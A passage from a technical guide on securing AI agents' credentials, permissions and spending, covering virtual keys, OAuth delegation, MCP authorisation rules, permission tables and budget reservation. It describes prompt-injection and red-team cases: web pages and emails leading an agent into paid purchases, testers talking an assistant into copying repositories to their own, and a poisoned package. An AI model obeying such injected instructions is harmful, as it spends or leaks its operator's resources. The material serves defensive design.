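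Thieves can also steal short-lived tokens directly. One group in Google's report set up a fake page for joining a group of AI users and tricked visitors into pasting an active access token, which let the attackers bypass passwords and multifactor authentication. Intruders also created their own accounts and keys to keep their access. A temporary token should therefore never let its holder create a permanent key.

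### Adding the key after the request leaves the agent

If a service issues only fixed keys, the company can use credential injection, in which the host sends a request without the real key to a separate process that adds the key and forwards the request. Google advises a similar setup for web and mobile apps, where users could otherwise extract the key from the code. The app contacts the company's own server, which calls Gemini.

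The second process needs at least its own user account, and preferably its own machine. If it shares the agent's account, an agent that can run commands may be able to read its files or environment variables.

The process that adds API keys to the agent's requests should attach each key only to requests for the service that issued it. Otherwise, a hijacked agent could address a request to the attacker's server, and the process would send the key there. The process should apply the same check to redirects, in which a server tells the caller to try another address. It should also remove the key from replies before passing them to the agent, because some services repeat parts of a request in their error messages.

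Key injection creates a new danger if the process that adds the keys trusts everyone who can reach it. A stranger could then spend the company's money without stealing a key, because the process would add one to the stranger's requests. According to Markovic, thieves already search for exposed model endpoints as well as keys.

The process therefore has to identify the caller, which it can do with a virtual key. This stand-in credential works only at the gateway, so a leak matters much less. A company can issue one to each agent or, better, to each run. If the gateway accepts connections only from the company's own network, a thief elsewhere can't use the virtual key. A thief inside the network can use it, but only for what that run may do and only until the run ends.

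Virtual keys also let the owner trace spending to a particular agent. If ten agents share one real key, the data service's invoice might show $4,000 of reports but not which agent bought them. If each agent has its own virtual key, the gateway can identify the buyer, and the owner can switch off that agent while the other nine continue. The agents must not have access to the program that issues virtual keys, or a hijacked agent could give itself a new key each time it reached a limit.

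### One credit report, step by step

Suppose the purchasing manager's agent needs a $4 credit report. At the start of the run, a separate program gives the host a virtual key that is valid for one hour and allows up to $50 of reports. The data service issues only fixed keys, so the gateway keeps the real key in a vault.

| Step | Credential in the message | What a thief could gain at this point |
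|---|---|---|
| The model writes a tool call with the supplier's registration number | None | The supplier's identity |
| The host sends the request to the gateway | Virtual key | Use of the gateway within the run's limits, for up to an hour |
| The gateway checks the request, adds the real key and calls the data service | Real key | Use of the whole account until someone cancels the key |
| The gateway returns the report to the host | None | The contents of the report |

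The real key appears only in the third step, between the gateway and the data service. The agent can print its environment, open every file on its machine and reveal its entire context without exposing the key. This shifts the risk to the gateway, which holds the keys for every agent and so needs stronger protection than any single agent.

The host's calls to the language model can take the same route. If they don't, the host still holds a real model key, the kind LLMjacking thieves want most. A company that protected access to its $4 credit reports but kept its model key in an environment variable would leave the more valuable of the two exposed.

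### What a hijacked agent can still do

An agent can misuse a key that it can't see. Suppose instructions on a supplier's web page cause the agent to request paid reports on 400 affiliates. The requests come from the right agent with a valid virtual key, so the gateway treats them like any others. It forwards twelve, at a cost of $48, and refuses the other 388 because only $2 of the budget is left. The manager then can't buy the three reports they wanted.

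With direct access and no limit, the same instruction would have cost $1,600. If the page had also led the agent to reveal the real key, a thief could have bought reports until the monthly quota of 1,000 ran out, at a cost of $4,000. The new arrangement greatly reduces the loss, but an attacker who can start new runs can repeat the attack. If the company starts a run for every email it receives, eighty hostile emails could waste $3,840 and leave only 40 reports in the month's quota.

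The agent can also cause harm without running up charges. It could download all of the company's old reports for free, then send their contents to an outsider in a search query or a message. The real key would still be safe in the vault, but the reports would have leaked because nobody had configured the gateway to refuse the downloads.

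## Choosing what the agent is allowed to do

Authentication establishes who is calling, and authorisation determines what that caller may do. In the supplier example, the virtual key handles authentication, but someone at the company still has to decide whether a purchasing agent needs the old credit reports and whose identity it should use to request them.

### Whose identity the agent uses

An agent can use the identity of the person it works for, a service account that many people share, or an identity of its own that also names the person it is acting for.

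| Identity | What the service's log shows | What a hijacked run can reach |
|---|---|---|
| The manager's own | The manager bought a report, even if the agent did | Everything the manager can reach |
| A shared service account | The purchasing software bought a report for somebody | Everything that any of its users might need |
| The agent's own, acting for the manager | The agent bought a report for the manager | Only what both may do, if the service checks both |

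*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, uses the term "impersonation" for an agent that takes on the manager's identity, because the service can't tell the two apart. If the log shows 400 credit reports under the manager's name, the company can't tell whether the manager requested them or a hostile web page led the agent to request them.

Mandiant investigated an intrusion that shows how much an attacker can do with one developer's access. An AI coding assistant on the developer's computer recommended a software package that an attacker had poisoned. After the package was installed, the attacker used the developer's open session to collect GitHub access tokens and spread a worm through about 100 internal code repositories.

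A shared service account gives the agent an identity separate from its users, but the account needs enough access to serve all of them. If an agent serves 20 departments and each may read only its own contracts, the account must be able to read all 20 sets, and one hijacked run can expose them all. The employee behind a call doesn't appear in the log, so an investigator has to match each entry against the agent host's records.

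Jones and colleagues use the term "delegation" for cases where an agent has its own identity and acts for a named user. The credential identifies both the user whose rights are being used and the agent using them. It can also list a chain, such as an agent and the sub-agent it started.

Delegation is the best of these arrangements, but many services don't support it yet. In the draft standard *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) argues that existing standards supply the parts but no consistent way to combine them. Soria Parra and Delimarsky explain in *The New MCP Roadmap* (2026) that MCP's authorisation rules are designed for a person to approve access in a browser. In later revisions, they plan to support agents that work while the user is away and agents that give sub-agents narrower rights.

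In the meantime, a company can give each agent a separate service account and have the gateway record which user started each run. The gateway must also enforce the user's limits, because the service checks only the agent's.

### Delegated access with OAuth, step by step

A scope is the set of actions and resources that a credential permits. Services usually give scopes short names. If the credit service had separate scopes called "reports:buy" and "reports:archive", an agent with only "reports:buy" could not download the old reports.

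OAuth is a standard that lets a user grant a program limited access without giving it a password. The program receives an access token, a string that it attaches to its calls. When the purchasing agent first uses a credit-report tool through MCP, the exchange goes like this:

1. The host calls the tool server without a token. The server refuses with a 401 error, which tells the host where to find the authorisation server (the system that issues tokens) and, ideally, which scope it needs.
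2. The host notes which authorisation server it is dealing with and opens that server's page in the manager's browser. The request names the scope and the tool server, and includes a scrambled version of a secret that the host has just created.
3. The manager signs in, reads what the host is asking for and approves it. The authorisation server sends a short-lived code back to the host through the browser.
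4. The host checks that the code came from the authorisation server it noted earlier. It then trades the code and the original secret for an access token. A thief who intercepts the code can't use it without the secret.
5. The host sends the token with every call. The tool server checks that the token is still valid, that it is the intended recipient and that the scope covers the action.

If the agent tries something outside its scope, the server can refuse with a 403 error that lists the missing scopes. The host can then request a token with more scopes, which usually means asking the manager again. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the current specification, recommends that the host include its existing scopes in the request so that it doesn't lose them. As a result, the token only gains permissions during a long run. An agent that needed to buy one report in the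 morning can still buy reports in the evening. Starting each run with a fresh, minimal token prevents permissions from building up across runs.

The starting token can also be too broad. If the server's first refusal doesn't name a scope, the host requests every scope that the server advertises. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* therefore advises server developers to advertise only a few low-risk scopes and request more when a call needs them.

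Token exchange turns one token into another for a specific purpose. Suppose the host has a token from the manager's sign-in and needs to buy a report in the manager's name. The host sends the authorisation server that token, another that identifies the agent, the address of the credit service and the scope "reports:buy". If company policy allows it, the authorisation server returns a new token that names both the manager and the agent and works only at the credit service. In Jones and colleagues' example, the new token lasts one minute.

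A token exchange can grant more than the requester intended. Jones and colleagues explain that a request for several scopes at several services covers every scope at every service. Asking for "read" and "buy" at both the credit service and a market-data service yields four permissions, even if the agent only needs to read from one and buy from the other. Making a separate request for each service avoids this. Cancelling the original token doesn't necessarily cancel tokens already obtained from it, which is a good reason to keep the new tokens short-lived.

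### What the MCP specification requires

The current revision of MCP is dated 28 July 2026. The next is due on 30 March 2027 (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026, *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*).

Authorisation remains optional, so a product can support MCP without checking any caller's permissions. Tool servers that run on the user's own machine and communicate through standard input and output should take their credentials from the environment instead, where other programs may be able to read them. For servers that the host reaches over the web and that do support authorisation, the main rules are:

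| Party | Rule |
|---|---|
| Host | Must name the tool server in every request for a token |
| Host | Must send a server only tokens from that server's own authorisation server |
| Tool server | Must reject any token meant for another recipient |
| Tool server | Must not pass the host's token on to another service |
| Authorisation server | Should issue short-lived tokens |

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a tool server to get a separate token for any other service it calls.

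Suppose a tool server allows each host ten credit reports an hour and forwards the host's own token to the credit service. Because the credit service accepts this token, the host, or anyone who steals the token, can call that service directly and bypass the limit. The credit service's log may show the tool server's calls as coming from someone else, which makes an incident harder to investigate. An intruder who breaks into either service can also use the token at the other.

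*Token Audience Validation and Security Compliance*, a design document for an MCP server that connects agents to the file-sharing software Nextcloud, describes this fault in a real product. The server passed tokens meant for itself straight to Nextcloud. Its developers planned to use tokens valid at both services by default, with token exchange as an option. Exchange is safer, because a thief who steals a token valid at both services can use it at either one.

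Older servers may not follow any of these rules. MCP launched in November 2024 with no authorisation framework and added one based on OAuth in March 2025. Since June 2025 it has required each token to be tied to one server (Dhamsania, 2026, *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*). A buyer should ask which revision a server follows, then test whether the server refuses a token meant for another service.

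An attacker who controls a server that passes this test can still put instructions in its results, and the agent may carry them out at other servers with tokens that are valid there. Dhamsania reports that attacks succeeded 78.3 per cent of the time when Unit 42 connected five MCP servers to one agent. Without a figure for an agent with one server, it is hard to say how much the number of servers mattered.

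### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority to do something for a person who isn't allowed to do it. The name comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), a "nearly true story" about a computer company in the 1970s. The company's compiler had permission to write in a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user chose the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it because it had permission to write there.

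Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own permission to write in the directory, and did not keep the two separate. Lecture slides from Aarhus University (2023) explain that simple fixes fail because a rule that protects the billing file by name leaves other sensitive files exposed, while a rule against writing anywhere in the directory blocks people with a good reason to write there.

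An agent that serves people with different rights is in the same position as the compiler. Suppose a purchasing agent's account can pay invoices of up to $50,000 because the finance director also uses the agent. A trainee, who may approve only $500, types, "Pay the $9,000 invoice from Northfield Fasteners." The model writes the tool call, and the host sends it with the agent's credential. The payment service checks the amount against the agent's $50,000 limit and pays the invoice. It would have refused the same request made with the trainee's own credential. Nobody stole a key, and the trainee may not have known about the limit.

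The remedy is to require that every party to the request has the right. For payments, the limit becomes

allowed amount = min(user's limit, agent's limit, run's limit)

If the company also limits each payment in an ordinary run to $2,000, the trainee can spend $500, the lowest of the three limits ($500, $50,000 and $2,000), and the finance director can spend $2,000. Likewise, an action without a price must be allowed for the user, the agent and the run. The gateway has to take the user's identity from the sign-in, because otherwise the trainee could raise the limit by typing "I am the finance director".

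This rule doesn't protect a powerful user from a hostile web page. If the director's agent follows an instruction on the page, the gateway applies the director's rights, and only the run's limit caps the payment at $2,000. Hardy's solution was the capability, a credential that identifies one thing and grants the right to use it. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) also proposes capabilities for agents. With a capability, the director would give the run permission to pay one particular invoice, so an instruction on the page could not redirect the money to another invoice.

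MCP servers that act as proxies have their own version of the problem. Some connect many hosts to one outside service using a single fixed identity. After a user approves that identity once, the outside service may store a cookie in the browser and skip the consent page next time. An attacker can then register a new client with the proxy and send the user a link. If the user clicks it, no consent page appears, and the proxy sends its authorisation code to the attacker, who can use it to reach the user's account. The specification therefore requires such proxies to get the user's consent for each newly registered client before contacting the outside service. The July revision deprecated the registration method that makes the attack possible, but proxies that still support it remain exposed.

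### An approved domain and a readable bucket

Mandiant's testers persuaded a company's AI assistant to send them the company's source code. The assistant managed code repositories and the systems that build and release software. As Pogorelec reports, the testers told it that it was taking part in an authorised security test and gave it an access token for a GitHub repository they controlled. GitHub was an approved domain, so the assistant copied sensitive internal repositories to the testers' repository.

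The domain rule worked as written, but the company's code and the testers' repository were on the same domain. The table compares this rule with others the company could have used.

| Rule | Would it have stopped the copying? |
|---|---|
| Connect only to GitHub | No, because both repositories were there |
| Only download and upload code | No, because copying needs nothing else |
| Upload only to the company's GitHub account | Yes |
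| Use only credentials that the gateway adds | Probably, because the testers' token would not have reached GitHub |
| Open only the repositories the task needs | Only in part, because the assistant could still have copied those |

The rule on the destination account is the simplest one that works. It depends on an argument of the call, so a firewall that checks only domain names can't apply it. The testers' story also worked because the assistant treated a claim in the conversation as permission. The story would not have affected a gateway that reads its permissions from a file the agent can't change.

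Unit 42's *Double Agents* describes a test of permissions that the customer had not chosen. The researchers deployed an agent on Vertex AI Agent Engine, Google's service for running agents in its cloud, and gave it a tool that requested credentials from the metadata service. Programs on a cloud machine use this internal address to get information about the machine and temporary access tokens. The tool received the token for the Google-managed account the agent ran under.

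By default, that account could read the contents of every storage bucket (a container for files) in the customer's project. An agent that needed one price list could therefore have read payroll files or backups in the same project. Preventing this would have required limiting which buckets the agent could read, because an agent limited to Google's storage service, or to reading without writing, could still have read them all.

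The token's scopes were even broader and could have extended to Gmail, Calendar and Drive. But the account also needed a permission in Google's identity and access management system to reach those services, and it didn't have that permission by default. Unit 42 still criticised the scopes because customers could not edit them.

Google has since revised its documentation and changed the deployment process, so the original code may no longer work. It also recommends replacing the default account with a customer-created one, which could have read access to a single bucket. The researchers built the malicious agent themselves, so their test shows what an attacker could reach after taking over an agent but provides little evidence of how hard the takeover would be. Mandiant's test provides better evidence of that difficulty because its testers needed only conversation and a token, though it was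 a single assessment of one assistant.

### A permission table for one agent

Suppose a company wants an agent to research suppliers, pay small invoices and run price comparisons on rented machines. The agent needs a search API, a payment API and a cloud account. The gateway would enforce the example figures below.

| Service | Allowed actions | Argument limits | Needs a person's approval | Refused |
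|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Search the web | 10 results; 200 characters per query | Nothing | Everything else |
| Payment | Look up invoices; pay invoices of up to $200 | Supplier already on the approved list; amount equal to the unpaid invoice | Invoices above $200 and up to $5,000 | Larger invoices, new suppliers, changes to bank details |
| Cloud | List, start and stop the agent's own machines | Two machines at once; 2 virtual processors each; one region; shutdown after four hours | A third machine, or one with up to 8 virtual processors | Larger machines, load balancers, new users, keys or permissions |

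The payment tool has no field for a bank account number. The gateway takes the number from the company's records, so an email saying that Northfield Fasteners has changed banks can't redirect the money. The amount has to match an invoice because the agent could otherwise pay a $5,000 bill in 25 instalments of $200 and never need approval. The agent must not be able to create or edit invoices, or it could make an invoice match any payment.

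Anyone who can get false invoices into the records can still cost the company money. Forty invoices of $200 each would add up to $8,000 without triggering a request for approval. Rules on arguments limit only individual calls, so the company also needs a cap on total payments.

The cloud rules would have blocked all five 48-processor machines in the DN42 incident, along with the load balancers. If a small machine costs 5 cents an hour, two of them running around the clock cost $2.40 a day. The ban on new users, keys and permissions matters more than the limit on machine size, because an agent that can change its own permissions can remove every other limit. The company should also set these limits in the cloud provider's permission system where it can, so that they still apply if someone gets around the gateway.

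An agent with a search tool can send information out in its queries. A hundred queries of 200 characters each can carry 20,000 characters, or several pages of a contract. Limiting queries to fewer characters would slow the leak but make the searches worse. It is safer to do web research in one run and open confidential contracts in another, passing only a short list of supplier names between them.

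Everything not on the list should be refused, because services keep adding functions and a list of forbidden actions would allow each new one until somebody noticed. OAuth scopes can express part of the table, such as the difference between looking up invoices and paying them. A scope called "payments:write" doesn't normally limit the amount or the recipient. However, the MCP specification lets a server require different scopes for different arguments, so a server could require "payments:large" for amounts over $200.

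### When a person has to approve

Asking a person to approve every call may not be safer than using a table, because of approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading requests and approve them out of habit. Suppose the agent does 30 runs a day with 40 calls each, and an employee spends ten seconds on each request. The employee would then spend three hours and twenty minutes a day reviewing 1,200 requests. If one harmful request arrives in a month of 20 working days, the employee has to spot one in 24,000.

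There is little evidence on how people handle permission requests from agents. *Security Best Practices* warns that users decline requests listing too many scopes, but gives no figures. Declining everything and approving everything are both failures, and both are reasons to ask less often. If the permission table sends an employee three requests a day instead of 1,200, the harmful request is one in 60, and the employee can spend two minutes on each. This only helps if the rules send the harmful request to the employee.

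The approval screen should show the supplier, the amount, the invoice number and the user who started the run. The gateway should build the screen from the call's arguments rather than the model's description, because a hijacked model could describe a $4,800 payment as a routine correction. MCP's guidance for installing a tool server with one click likewise requires the host to show the exact command in full.

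Each approval should cover one call with the exact arguments the employee reviewed, and it should expire after a short time. If the agent changes the amount, it needs a new approval. If nobody answers, the gateway should refuse the call. It should also stop the run after two or three rejections. Otherwise, the agent could keep sending the same request until a tired employee agrees.

Human approval is a poor fit for requests the reviewer has no way to judge, even if they are rare. In the intrusion that began with a poisoned package, an approval prompt would have shown the developer a plausible name and a recommendation from a trusted assistant. Mandiant advises checking such packages automatically against a list of approved software and a checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.

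## Setting spending limits that stop a run in time

Rules on machine sizes and invoice amounts limit what one call can cost, but an agent can still make too many permitted calls. The resulting loss depends on how fast the agent spends and how soon it stops:

money at risk = spending rate × time until the run stops

In the DN42 incident, an agent ran up a bill of $6,531 in about 24 hours, or roughly $272 an hour. At that rate, stopping it after five minutes would have kept the bill to about $23. The true figure would probably have been lower, because the agent kept adding machines and so spent less at the start.

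The table applies the formula to three cases from earlier sections. The 12-hour figures are extrapolations, since two of the cases ended sooner.

| Case | Spending per hour | Cost after 5 seconds | After 10 minutes | After 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DN42 machines | $272 | $0.38 | $45 | $3,266 |
| Accounting agent in a loop | $50,000 | $69 | $8,333 | $600,000 |
| Stolen keys sold through Jet Night | $125,000 | $174 | $20,833 | $1.5 million |

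A person could have handled the DN42 case after an alert, but the other two needed software to stop the calls. Even with software, an agent keeps spending until the limit takes effect. If a $100 limit takes effect ten minutes late, the accounting agent spends $8,333 more than the limit.

### Why billing alerts arrive too late

Cloud providers offer budget alerts, but these depend on billing data that may be hours old. AWS updates the figures in its Budgets tool up to three times a day, usually 8 to 12 hours apart, and warns that costs may pass the threshold before the alert arrives. At its average rate of spending, the DN42 agent would have passed a $100 budget after 22 minutes. If the next update had come 12 hours after that, the bill would have reached about $3,366.

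A company can connect such an alert to an automatic stop. AWS re:Post's *Governing Amazon Bedrock Costs* describes a small program that runs when a team has spent its whole budget for Bedrock, AWS's model service. The program adds a rule that denies the team further model calls and overrides its existing permissions. It can't run until the billing data arrives, so the article suggests setting the budget below the true limit.

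A buffer works for steady spending. A team that spends $20 an hour needs a buffer of about $240 to cover a 12-hour delay, but the accounting agent would have used that up in 17 seconds. The rule also blocks only model calls, so it wouldn't have shut down the DN42 machines.

According to InfoQ, AWS logs a request to start a machine or call a model within minutes, but the cost can take a day to appear in billing data. An alert on any request for a large machine could therefore have reached the DN42 operator while the bill was still under $50, though the operator would have had to be awake to act on it.

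### Reserving money before each call

The host can avoid waiting for the provider's figures by keeping its own total. In the simplest version, it adds each charge when a call finishes and refuses new calls once the total reaches the budget. The last call can still push spending over the budget, and the overrun is larger when several calls run at once.

Suppose a run has spent $9.20 of its $10 budget when three sub-agents each make a call that could cost up to $0.50. The host checks the total for each call, finds $9.20 every time and admits all three. If each costs the full amount, the run ends at $10.70. Adding each call's maximum cost to the total before checking it doesn't prevent this, because $9.70 is also within the budget.

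The host reserves a call's maximum cost before the call starts. When the call ends, the host replaces the reserved amount with the actual charge and releases the difference.

| Event | Spent | Reserved | Still available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the calls | $9.20 | $0.00 | $0.80 |
| Host admits call A and reserves $0.50 | $9.20 | $0.50 | $0.30 |
| Host refuses calls B and C | $9.20 | $0.50 | $0.30 |
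| Call A finishes and costs $0.12 | $9.32 | $0.00 | $0.68 |
| Host admits call B on its second attempt | $9.32 | $0.50 | $0.18 |

The host can hold calls B and C until call A finishes instead of rejecting them. But it must check the balance and record the reservation in one indivisible step. Otherwise, two checks could both show $0.80 available before the host records either reservation.

If B is the budget, m the most that one call can cost and k the number of calls that may run at once, the limits on total spending are:

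checking after each call: total < B + k × m

reserving before each call: total ≤ B

With a $10 budget and three simultaneous calls at 50 cents each, the first formula gives $11.50, because the total might already be $9.99 when the calls arrive. If fifty sub-agents each made such a call at once, spending could reach almost $35. The second formula holds only if no call costs more than the amount reserved for it, because any excess adds to the total.

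In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) compared several of these methods on a retry loop with a budget of about half a cent. Limits on the number of steps, which many agent frameworks offer, let spending reach up to 14 times the budget. Two tools, including the gateway software LiteLLM, checked spending only after each call, so one call could exceed the budget before they refused the next. Khan's own budget library, which reserves money before each call, kept every run within the budget. A Python imitation of the same method overspent with two of the three providers because it relied on rough estimates and reserved too little.

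For a single agent, the estimates mattered more than the software. Khan wrote the library in Rust, a programming language whose compiler can reject code that uses the same budget twice, but a four-line Python counter did just as well with the same estimates. When a parent agent shared a budget among several agents at once, an unprotected Python version overspent in all 30 runs. A version with a lock, which lets only one agent update the balance at a time, never overspent. The 30 runs were probably nearly identical, so they show that the fault is real but not how often it would occur in practice.

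Khan also collected 63 confirmed reports of budget overruns from 21 open-source projects. The largest single loss was about $2,150, and no one stopped any of the overruns before it had cost at least one user money. Khan chose projects partly because they had such reports, so the collection can't show how common overruns are.

### Estimating the most a call can cost

A reservation needs a maximum price. For a call to a language model, it is:

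maximum cost = input tokens × input price + output cap × output price + tool fees

In the third step of the supplier task, the model reads 12,900 tokens. The output cap is 2,000 tokens, so the host reserves 10.3 cents for input and 8 cents for output on Claude Fable 5.2. The model writes only 200 tokens, so the call costs 11.1 cents and the host releases the other 7.2 cents. The host reserves the $12 for the three credit reports separately, before it sends those orders.

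The estimate has to use the highest price that could apply. If the host stores the prompt in a one-hour cache, the input price doubles. If the provider runs web searches during the call, the host must allow for the search fees and the text the searches return, which it can't measure beforehand.

Khan's default method estimated the number of input tokens from the length of the text. On Anthropic's models, the actual count could be 1.88 times the estimate when the tool descriptions were complicated, so Khan doubled the estimate. As a result, the average reservation was about six times the actual charge, though the median was 2.5 times. A method that learned from earlier calls lowered the median to 2.1 times. Asking the provider to count the tokens made reservations nearly exact but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call.

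Large reservations cost nothing when the customer pays by invoice, but they can block useful work. If a ten-cent call reserves 62 cents, a $10 budget allows only 16 calls at once, although it would cover 100. A company that runs many agents in parallel may therefore find the extra second worthwhile.

The formula can fail for reasoning models. Khan warns that some providers bill for hidden reasoning that the ordinary output cap doesn't limit. For those models, the provider's own setting for reasoning length has to be the main control, with reservation as a second check.

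Some tools don't publish a price. The gateway software Hadrian reserves ten cents per call by default and corrects the figure afterwards, according to its *Budget Enforcement*. This is reasonable for calls that cost a few cents, but if each call costs $4, ten simultaneous calls reserve $1 and spend $40. It is safer to ask the service for a quote, or to limit the argument that sets the price, such as the number of records. If neither is possible, a person should approve the first call, and the host can then reserve somewhat more than the highest charge so far.

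The final price of a rented machine isn't known when the agent orders it, so the host has to set a maximum lifetime for the machine and reserve the cost of running it that long. A $2-an-hour machine that shuts down after four hours needs an $8 reservation. If an agent with a $50 budget tried to order fifty of these machines, it would get six.

When a call fails or times out, the host may be unable to determine whether the service charged for it. Khan's library counts the whole reservation as spent. This may stop the run early, but releasing the money could let the agent spend it twice. The host can correct the total later from the provider's bill.

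### Limits for runs, agents, users and the organisation

In the earlier example, eighty hostile emails could waste $3,840 because each started a run with its own $50 budget. A $200 daily limit for the agent would stop the purchases during the fifth run.

A daily limit would also catch an agent that places many orders, each too small to need approval, as in an example from AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* (2026).

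The following limits would suit the supplier agent, though the amounts are fictional.

| Level | Limit | Near the limit | At the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | $50 | Tell the model to finish with what it has | Save the work and stop |
| Agent | $200 a day | Slow its calls and alert its owner | Refuse paid calls until the owner decides |
| User | $300 a day across all agents | Warn the user | Ask the user's manager |
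| Organisation | $5,000 a month | Alert the finance department | Stop everything except essential services |

Each call has to fit within all four limits, and the host reserves the call's cost against each one. An agent with only $3 left for the day can't buy a $4 report, even if its run has $40 left.

Limits over different periods can also be combined so that one day's spending can't use up the monthly budget. LiteLLM's *Budgets, Rate Limits* gives the example of a virtual key limited to $10 a day and $100 a month. The daily total resets at midnight UTC, so a loop running then can spend nearly $20 within a few minutes. A company that can't accept this should also use the per-run limit.

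The rules for combining limits can leave gaps. In LiteLLM, a user's personal budget doesn't apply to a key that belongs to a team, so the administrator has to set a separate limit for that user within the team. The overall budget also has no effect if LiteLLM has no database to store spending. LiteLLM then lets calls through without checking them against the budget, and the only sign is a warning in the log at start-up.

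**Slowing an agent's calls** reduces its spending rate and gives a person time to respond. The accounting agent's calls averaged $3.30 each, so at one call a minute it would have spent about $200 an hour, compared with $50,000 in its loop. AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* recommends slowing calls during heavy but normal use and fully stopping a runaway session. Slowing calls does not reduce spending on machines the agent has already rented.

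Switching to a cheaper model keeps the work going, but it may not save money right away because the new model can't use the old one's prompt cache. With a history of 100,000 tokens, the next call's input costs 2 cents from the cache on Fable 5.2 and 10 cents without a cache on Claude Haiku 4.5, so switching just before the end of a run can raise its cost. Switching also doesn't reduce tool fees, which made up 97 per cent of the supplier task's cost.

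When a key reaches its limit for one model, LiteLLM can automatically send later requests to the next model on a list instead of returning an error. Each model has its own limit, so a list of three models with $10 each allows $30 of spending in total unless the key also has an overall limit. The company should record every switch between models, since otherwise nobody may know why the answers got worse.

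Asking a person to approve more spending makes sense when the run is expensive but may be worth finishing. The request should show how much the agent has spent, what it has produced and the additional amount requested. The run must pause until the person responds, and the host should shut down any machines it doesn't need during the pause.

To stop a run, the host needs to refuse the next model call, cancel waiting calls, stop the sub-agents and shut down rented machines. It should reserve a small sum, perhaps 50 cents in this example, so the model can write up what it has found.

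### Microsoft's case against monthly caps

Microsoft built a system called TokenOps to limit the cost of each run. Microsoft argues that a monthly cap on an API key can't stop a run that is overspending, because the total is known only after the run has finished. The cap also can't show which run was responsible, since many runs may share one key and one run may use several.

Some spending caps work from live totals, and Microsoft's comparison lists three gateways that can stop calls as they happen. But a monthly cap acts only when the whole month's budget is gone. If $4,000 is left, one run can spend all of it, which also stops every other agent using the same key. A company can avoid sharing keys by giving each run its own virtual key.

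TokenOps attaches an identifier to each run and records every model call in a shared ledger. Ordinary code, not a language model, applies ten rules to the run. When the run has spent about 80 per cent of its budget, the code switches to a cheaper model and tells the agent to answer from the information it already has. If the next call could cost more than the remaining budget, the code shortens the permitted output or stops the run. Other rules limit the number of steps, repeated actions that bring no progress, oversized tool results and simultaneous calls. A stopped run can't continue until an operator allows it.

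An early version had a serious bug. A research agent and a summarising agent shared a $2 budget for a run, but each tracked only its own spending in memory, so together they could spend $4 without either agent's check failing. Microsoft fixed this by moving the total to the shared ledger.

The fix slows each call, because a strict check requires the host to read the shared ledger first. By default, TokenOps reads a local copy and updates the ledger just after the call. This is faster, but the local copy can be out of date when several agents spend at once, which brings back a smaller version of the same fault. The strict check is the better choice for tools that cost dollars per call.

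In Microsoft's test of 27 runs, TokenOps cut the average cost from 6.8 cents to 1.4 cents and raised the number of runs that finished within the cap from 18 to 26. The comparison agents had no cost controls, so the test doesn't show that TokenOps beats a simple limit on each run. A run that finishes within the cap may also still give a wrong answer, and Microsoft acknowledges that its rules can't judge correctness.

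### Dividing one budget among several agents

In *Agent Contracts*, Ye and Tan (2026) propose that every agent should start with written limits on tokens, calls, searches, money and time, along with a definition of success and of when it must stop. An agent that delegates work must divide its own allowance among the agents it delegates to, so that their combined limits never exceed that allowance. They suggest keeping back 10 to 15 per cent for coordination and returning unspent money to a common pool.

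With a $50 budget and a 10 per cent reserve, a parent agent has $45 to share. If it gives three sub-agents $15 each and the first finishes after spending $6, the other $9 goes back to the pool. The parent can then give it to a sub-agent that needs more.

Ye and Tan tested limits on 70 programming problems, with one agent writing solutions and another reviewing them. With no token limit and up to six rounds, the agents used an average of 34,606 tokens. With a limit of 50,000 tokens and three rounds, they used an average of 3,461, or 90 per cent less. Token use varied enormously in the runs without a token limit, so a few very long runs probably account for much of the reduction. The agents with limits also received regular updates on their budget, which may have led them to keep their work shorter.

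The share of problems solved fell from 60.0 to 52.9 per cent, or five fewer problems out of 70. The difference was not statistically significant, but a test of this size could easily miss a real loss.

A second experiment divided 100,000 tokens among three research agents. The shares stayed within the total in all 50 runs, but one agent with a 40,000-token share had used 56,000 before the software stopped it. Ye and Tan's system counts tokens after each call, so an agent can exceed its share even when the budget is divided correctly. Combining the division with reservation would prevent most of this overspending.

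Telling an agent its budget is useful but can't replace the spending check. Ye and Tan cite research in which models often exceeded tight token budgets stated in the prompt.

### What the providers' own caps do

Model and cloud providers now offer several controls, and their names don't always make clear whether they stop anything.

| Control | What it covers | What happens at the limit | How quickly |
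|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI spend alert | A month's use by a project or organisation | Sends a notice; calls continue | Does not stop calls |
| OpenAI hard limit | The same | Refuses calls with a 429 error | After a short delay |
| Gemini API project cap | A month's use by a project | Refuses calls with a 429 error | After about ten minutes |
| AWS Budgets | Costs or usage over a chosen period | Sends a notice; can also trigger an action | After the next update, often hours later |
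| AWS AgentCore limits | One request to an agent | Stops the agent | During the run |

OpenAI's *Spend limits* says that enforcement is not instantaneous and that spending can slightly exceed a hard limit. Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* (Stephen and Babar, 2026) says that its delay is about ten minutes and that customers must pay for anything they use in that time. PPC Land mentions a developer whose charges grew by $200 in 20 minutes. A ten-minute delay would cost about $100 at that rate and more than $20,000 at the Jet Night rate.

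Google also caps each billing account according to its payment history. Google lists the monthly caps as $250 in the first paid tier, $2,000 in the second and from $20,000 to over $100,000 in the third. An account moves up automatically as its owner spends more, so a long-standing customer may have a cap far above what it wants to risk. The owner should also set a lower cap on the project.

Anthropic's limits for API customers are also monthly. Its *Set Spend Limit* describes limits for a whole organisation or a single workspace, and for individual users on the Enterprise plan. These limits can cap total spending, but a company that wants to stop one bad run on the first of the month needs a smaller limit of its own.

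AWS's limits apply much sooner. According to AWS, AgentCore, its service for running agents, stops an agent by default after 75 cycles of reasoning and action or after an hour. It has no token limit unless the customer sets one. If each cycle makes one call and the history grows as in the earlier 500-call example, the input for 75 cycles costs $25.20 on Fable 5.2. The total could be far higher if each cycle buys something.

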